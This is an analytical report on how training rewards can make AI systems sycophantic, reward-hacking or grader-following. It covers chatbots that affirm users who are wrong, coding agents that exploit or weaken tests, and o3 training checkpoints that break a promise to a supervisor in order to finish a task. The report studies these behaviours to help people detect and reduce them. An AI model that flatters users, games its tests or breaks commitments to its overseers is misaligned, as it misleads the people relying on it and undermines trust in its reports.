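People use companion chatbots for conversation and emotional support, and many ask general assistants for the same help. Users' preferences are a particularly poor guide to quality in these conversations. In Chatbot Arena, voters' preference for responses that agreed with the user was strongest when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to measure how agreement from an AI affects people. In two, people imagined themselves on the wrong side of a dispute and read an AI-written reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

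After the live chat, people who had talked to the affirming version felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The written replies had larger effects, with people feeling 43–62% more in the right and 21–28% less willing to make amends. Yet participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality and, in the live chat, were 13% more inclined to use the model again for similar questions. A developer that trained on these ratings, or chose between models by how often users return, would reward affirming replies despite their harmful effects.

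The users had little chance of noticing the bias. In the live chat, 7% of those with the affirming model described it as objective or unbiased in their written comments, compared with 8% of those with the critical model. A more neutral tone did not reduce the effect on people's judgement. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

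The size of these effects depends on the comparison, which was between an affirming model and one instructed to disapprove. The affirming model was realistic, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did in the same conversations, but few companies would release the disapproving one. The experiment had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Making a real chatbot less sycophantic may therefore change behaviour less than the experiments suggest. All the participants were in the United States, and people in other cultures may react differently.

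The study also doesn't show whether RLHF caused the sycophancy, because it compared finished models with people, not with earlier checkpoints of the same models. In the live chat, a system instruction produced the behaviour. The GPT-4o version in the first part of the study dated from November 2024, so the April 2025 update can't explain that version's results. Cheng and colleagues argue that training for immediate satisfaction has probably made models more appeasing. The study's ratings support one step of that argument, that people prefer to be affirmed, but there are no data on which ratings developers trained on or how that training changed the models. In an Associated Press report carried by WTOP, Daniel Khashabi of Johns Hopkins University says it is hard to know whether chatbots are mirroring human societies or something else is responsible.

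Individual cases show how much harm a mistake can do. El País Uruguay's *Cuando la IA te da siempre la razón* recounts how Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent three weeks in May 2025 convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical discovery with consequences for world security. He contacted security agencies about it, and whenever he had doubts, ChatGPT produced new arguments. He learned that the discovery wasn't real only when he checked it with Gemini.

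Single-question tests would miss such a case. Clubic's *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* describes Psychosis-Bench, which simulates users with delusional beliefs in 16 scenarios of 12 exchanges each. Companies that run companion chatbots should test conversations at least this long, because their users return day after day. It is still an inference that companion products are more exposed than general assistants. It depends on the assumption that their makers train on ratings or on whether users return, and few say whether they do.

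### Medical and legal assistants

Researchers worry, WTOP reports, that a sycophantic assistant could lead doctors to confirm their first hunch instead of exploring other diagnoses. They infer this from how general models behave, but a calculation shows why the concern deserves attention.

Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis is right 80% of the time. The assistant agrees with 95% of the correct diagnoses and, because it is sycophantic, with 60% of the wrong ones. After it agrees, the diagnosis is right with probability

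$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 86\%.$$

If the doctor believes that the assistant agrees with only 10% of wrong diagnoses, the same calculation gives 97%. The doctor now expects an error in 3% of these cases when the true figure is 14%. The assistant has done little to improve the diagnosis but a great deal to make the doctor stop looking. (All these numbers are invented.)

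Whether anyone detects an error depends on who is asking. A specialist may recognise a bad medical answer that a patient would usually miss. A client who asks whether a legal claim is strong will probably enjoy hearing that it is, and may not learn otherwise until a court decides months later. User ratings collected on the day of the conversation can't record that outcome.

Products that give medical or legal advice may also be harder to correct. Many are general models with added instructions and documents, so the company responsible for the advice did not choose the reward and can't change it. Ratings from doctors or lawyers help correct the model only if they are used to train it, though they are still useful for testing.

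### Coding agents rewarded by tests

A coding agent writes, edits and runs programs, and reacts to the results. Developers can train it on whether its programs pass a set of automatic tests, without using human preferences. This avoids the error of raters giving too high a score to answers that agree with them, but a faulty test is also a specification error, because a program that doesn't do the job can still get full marks.

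The closed-form solution for the optimal policy shows where this matters most. If every pass earns 1 and every failure 0, optimisation multiplies the probability of all passing responses by the same factor. The share of cheats among the passes therefore stays what it was in the reference policy,

$$\frac{h}{h+g},$$

where $h$ is the probability of passing by exploiting the test and $g$ the probability of passing honestly. Suppose $h$ is 1%. On an easy task with $g = 50\%$, cheats make up 2% of passes. On a hard task with $g = 0.1\%$, they make up 91%. At β = 0.1, nearly every response passes after training, so the agent cheats on the hard task about 90% of the time.

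The risk is therefore greatest on tasks the model can barely solve, which are often the ones a developer most wants to train on. Before training, a team can read a sample of the starting model's passing solutions to estimate what share are cheats, then repair the tests or drop the task. If better tests reduced $h$ to 0.01%, that share would fall to 9% on the hard task. The formula treats each task separately, but a trick that works on many tasks may spread further than it predicts, because training reinforces the trick each time.

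#### From exploiting tests to following the grader

How far such habits spread is disputed. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models trained in the company's production coding environments, using synthetic documents as well as reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises their result as strong and consistent misalignment that extended beyond the hacks. It also describes an experiment with reinforcement learning alone, in which a model learned to exploit its tests and sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar environments, but did not become broadly misaligned. Faulty rewards taught models to exploit their tests in both experiments. The difference in method may explain why only the first produced broad misalignment, though the experiments also used different models and tasks.

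*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, studies a related tendency called reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, whether the grader is a reward model, a set of tests or a monitoring system. A model can exploit a test without being reward-seeking. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), explains that a model may have learned a fixed habit of marking difficult tests as "skip" without representing a grader at all. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as good behaviour earns reward.

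When the grader rewards what the developers want, ordinary tests can't show whether a model is following the grader or the developers. The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained each further on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents implied that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task completed at all costs. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows how much the model follows the grader rather than the leadership.

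In one test, a coding agent promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without the tool. The researchers ran this test on two checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
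| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 runs, so chance can't explain the late checkpoint's difference. Before the extra documents, that checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Dependence on the grader also increased, on average, across 14 coding tests that used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. It changed comparatively little when the documents set the users' wishes against the leadership's.

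As a check, the researchers applied the method to an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that another group had trained to exploit tests. The trained model shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A Kimi K2.5 model with similar but less effective training shifted much less.

These results are direct evidence about training, but not about the released o3, which also had safety training. A better reward alone may not fix the behavior they show, since a model can follow its grader even when the grader is right. They also make a coding agent's good test results less reassuring, because the agent may be honest only where it expects a grader to reward honesty. A company should test agents on its own code, with checks the agent can't see, and have people read some of the changes that passed. Users who see that a program runs may not notice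 that the agent weakened a test to make it pass.

### Image generators tuned on preferences

Developers can also train an image generator on people's choices between two pictures. Wang and colleagues list high-contrast artefacts among the superficial features that scores learned from such choices tend to reward. A user can see that a single picture is garish, but loss of variety is harder to notice because it appears only across many pictures.

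Suppose that half of a generator's portraits have a certain look and that raters choose it 55% of the time. If training follows the same KL-penalised objective with β = 0.1, the odds of that look rise by a factor of $(0.55/0.45)^{10} \approx 7.4$, and 88% of portraits will have it. Each portrait may be good on its own, but if the look is lighter skin or a thinner body, the harm falls on people who may never use the product. This is an inference from how preference training works. Comparing a few hundred images per prompt from before and after preference tuning would test it for a particular generator.

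### Models built by smaller teams

Small teams often start from an open model and take their reward from a public reward model or an AI judge. Their system then inherits biases from these sources, such as a preference for lists or for agreeing with users who are wrong.

Copying a published recipe is also risky if the team keeps the recipe's β but uses a reward model whose scores are more widely spread. At β = 0.1, tripling a reward gap of 0.2 raises the multiplier on the odds of agreement from about 7 to about 400.

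Unlike most customers of the large labs, the team can also audit the reward model and every checkpoint, and retrain if necessary. It should use a different judge for the final evaluation, because the one that supplied the reward will score the result highly. People who only download the finished model can do some of this work if the starting model is public too. But two models tuned on the same public reward model may share a fault, so their agreement on an answer is weak evidence that it is correct.

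### The systems compared

The table gives a judgement for each class of system and separates direct evidence from inference.

| System | How a bias could grow | Can users detect it? | Cost of a mistake | Who can change the training | Direct evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistants | Human, user and AI ratings reward agreement | Sometimes for facts, rarely for advice | Usually small, but spread over many users | The developer | Models affirm users far more than people do and give way on facts | RLHF is an important cause |
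| Companion and advice chatbots | Ratings and return visits reward validation | Rarely | Damaged relationships, reinforced delusions | The developer, often not the operator | People prefer affirming replies that make them less willing to make amends | Companion products are more exposed than general assistants |
| Medical and legal assistants | They inherit a general model's bias | Experts sometimes, others rarely | Very high | Usually the supplier of the underlying model | Sycophancy in general models | It carries over to professional use |
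| Coding agents | Faulty tests reward cheating | Only by inspecting the code and tests | From wasted time to insecure software | The developer | Cheating in experiments; o3 checkpoints that increasingly follow the grader | How often released agents do the same |
| Image generators | Quick choices reward striking or conventional pictures | In one picture, yes; across many, rarely | Stereotypes and lost variety | The developer | Superficial features in preference scores | How strongly a given product's training amplified them |
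| Small teams' models | Public reward models and AI judges pass on biases | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | The team itself | Biases measured in public reward models and judges | How strongly they appear in a given model |

Medical and legal assistants have the least direct evidence in the table, but their failures could be among the most harmful, so the missing evidence is a reason to test them before deployment. Models built by small teams may be highly exposed, but those teams are best placed to find and fix the fault.

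### What a company can do through an API

Many companies use a model only through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. They can't see the reward or the earlier checkpoints, so they can't establish what caused a bias, but they can measure the behaviour their own users will encounter.

A company can run a simple test for sycophancy using 400 questions from its field with known answers. It asks the model each question twice in neutral wording, then a third time with a wrong answer suggested by the user. Suppose the model gets 360 right the first time and, of those, gets 18 wrong on the neutral repeat and 54 wrong with the suggestion. The error rates are 5% and 15%, so the suggestion accounts for about 10 percentage points and ordinary inconsistency for the rest. Without the neutral repeat, the company would attribute all 15 points to sycophancy and overestimate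 it by half.

The company should then dispute some of the answers, both right and wrong, because a good assistant concedes when the user is correct. It should test longer conversations separately, and flattery too, since flattery and false agreement may not occur together. It should run all of these tests with its own system prompt and repeat them whenever the provider changes the model. If the API allows it, the company can fix the model version so that the model doesn't change unexpectedly between tests.

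Several changes don't require retraining. Myra Cheng, who led the Science study, suggests instructing chatbots to challenge users more, for instance by starting a response with "Wait a minute." WTOP also cites a working paper by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found less sycophancy when a chatbot first turned the user's statement into a question. A company could automatically turn "this contract is obviously void" into "is this contract void?" Removing "obviously" may help too, since Khashabi has observed that more emphatic users get more sycophantic answers.

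Each of these changes can go wrong. An instruction to disagree may produce a model that finds fault with everybody, like the critical version in the live-chat experiment. Rephrasing "I am allergic to penicillin" as a question would remove a fact the model needs. So the company should rerun the whole test after a change, including the questions where the user is right. If the model still agrees with too many errors, the company can give it trusted documents, send risky cases to a person, or switch to another model.

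If a new prompt improves a model's behavior, that doesn't show what caused the problem. The prompt may suppress a habit that RLHF created or one the model had already learned from its pretraining text.

### Why exposure can't rank named products

Ranking products by exposure would require knowing where their rewards come from, how those rewards are weighted, how strongly the models were optimised for them, and how often the behaviour in question occurs before and after preference training. Laboratories publish very little of this information. Their system cards mainly report how finished models behave. Even OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, which is unusually detailed, gives no reward weights.

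A deployed system's behaviour alone is a poor guide to what its reward favours. Suppose two assistants each endorse a false claim in 5% of cases. Before RLHF, the first did so in 1% of cases, so training multiplied the odds by about 5. The second did so in 20%, so training cut the odds to about a fifth. Testing only the finished assistants can't distinguish them, although the first one's reward favours agreement and the second one's favours correction. Further optimisation of the same rewards would make the first endorse false claims more often and the second less often.

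Comparisons between systems are also distorted because some companies disclose more faults than others. According to WTOP's report, Anthropic has done the most public work on sycophancy among the leading companies, so a ranking based on published faults would count that work against it and favour companies that publish nothing. The o3 findings are public because OpenAI took part in the research, and they can't show whether other laboratories' checkpoints would do better.

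Outside inspection of training could provide some of the missing information. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026), Apollo Research argued that such inspections should become a standard part of safety work on the most advanced models. Until inspectors have that access, buyers can compare products only by how particular versions behave on a particular test, and the most useful test is one built from the buyer's own prompts.
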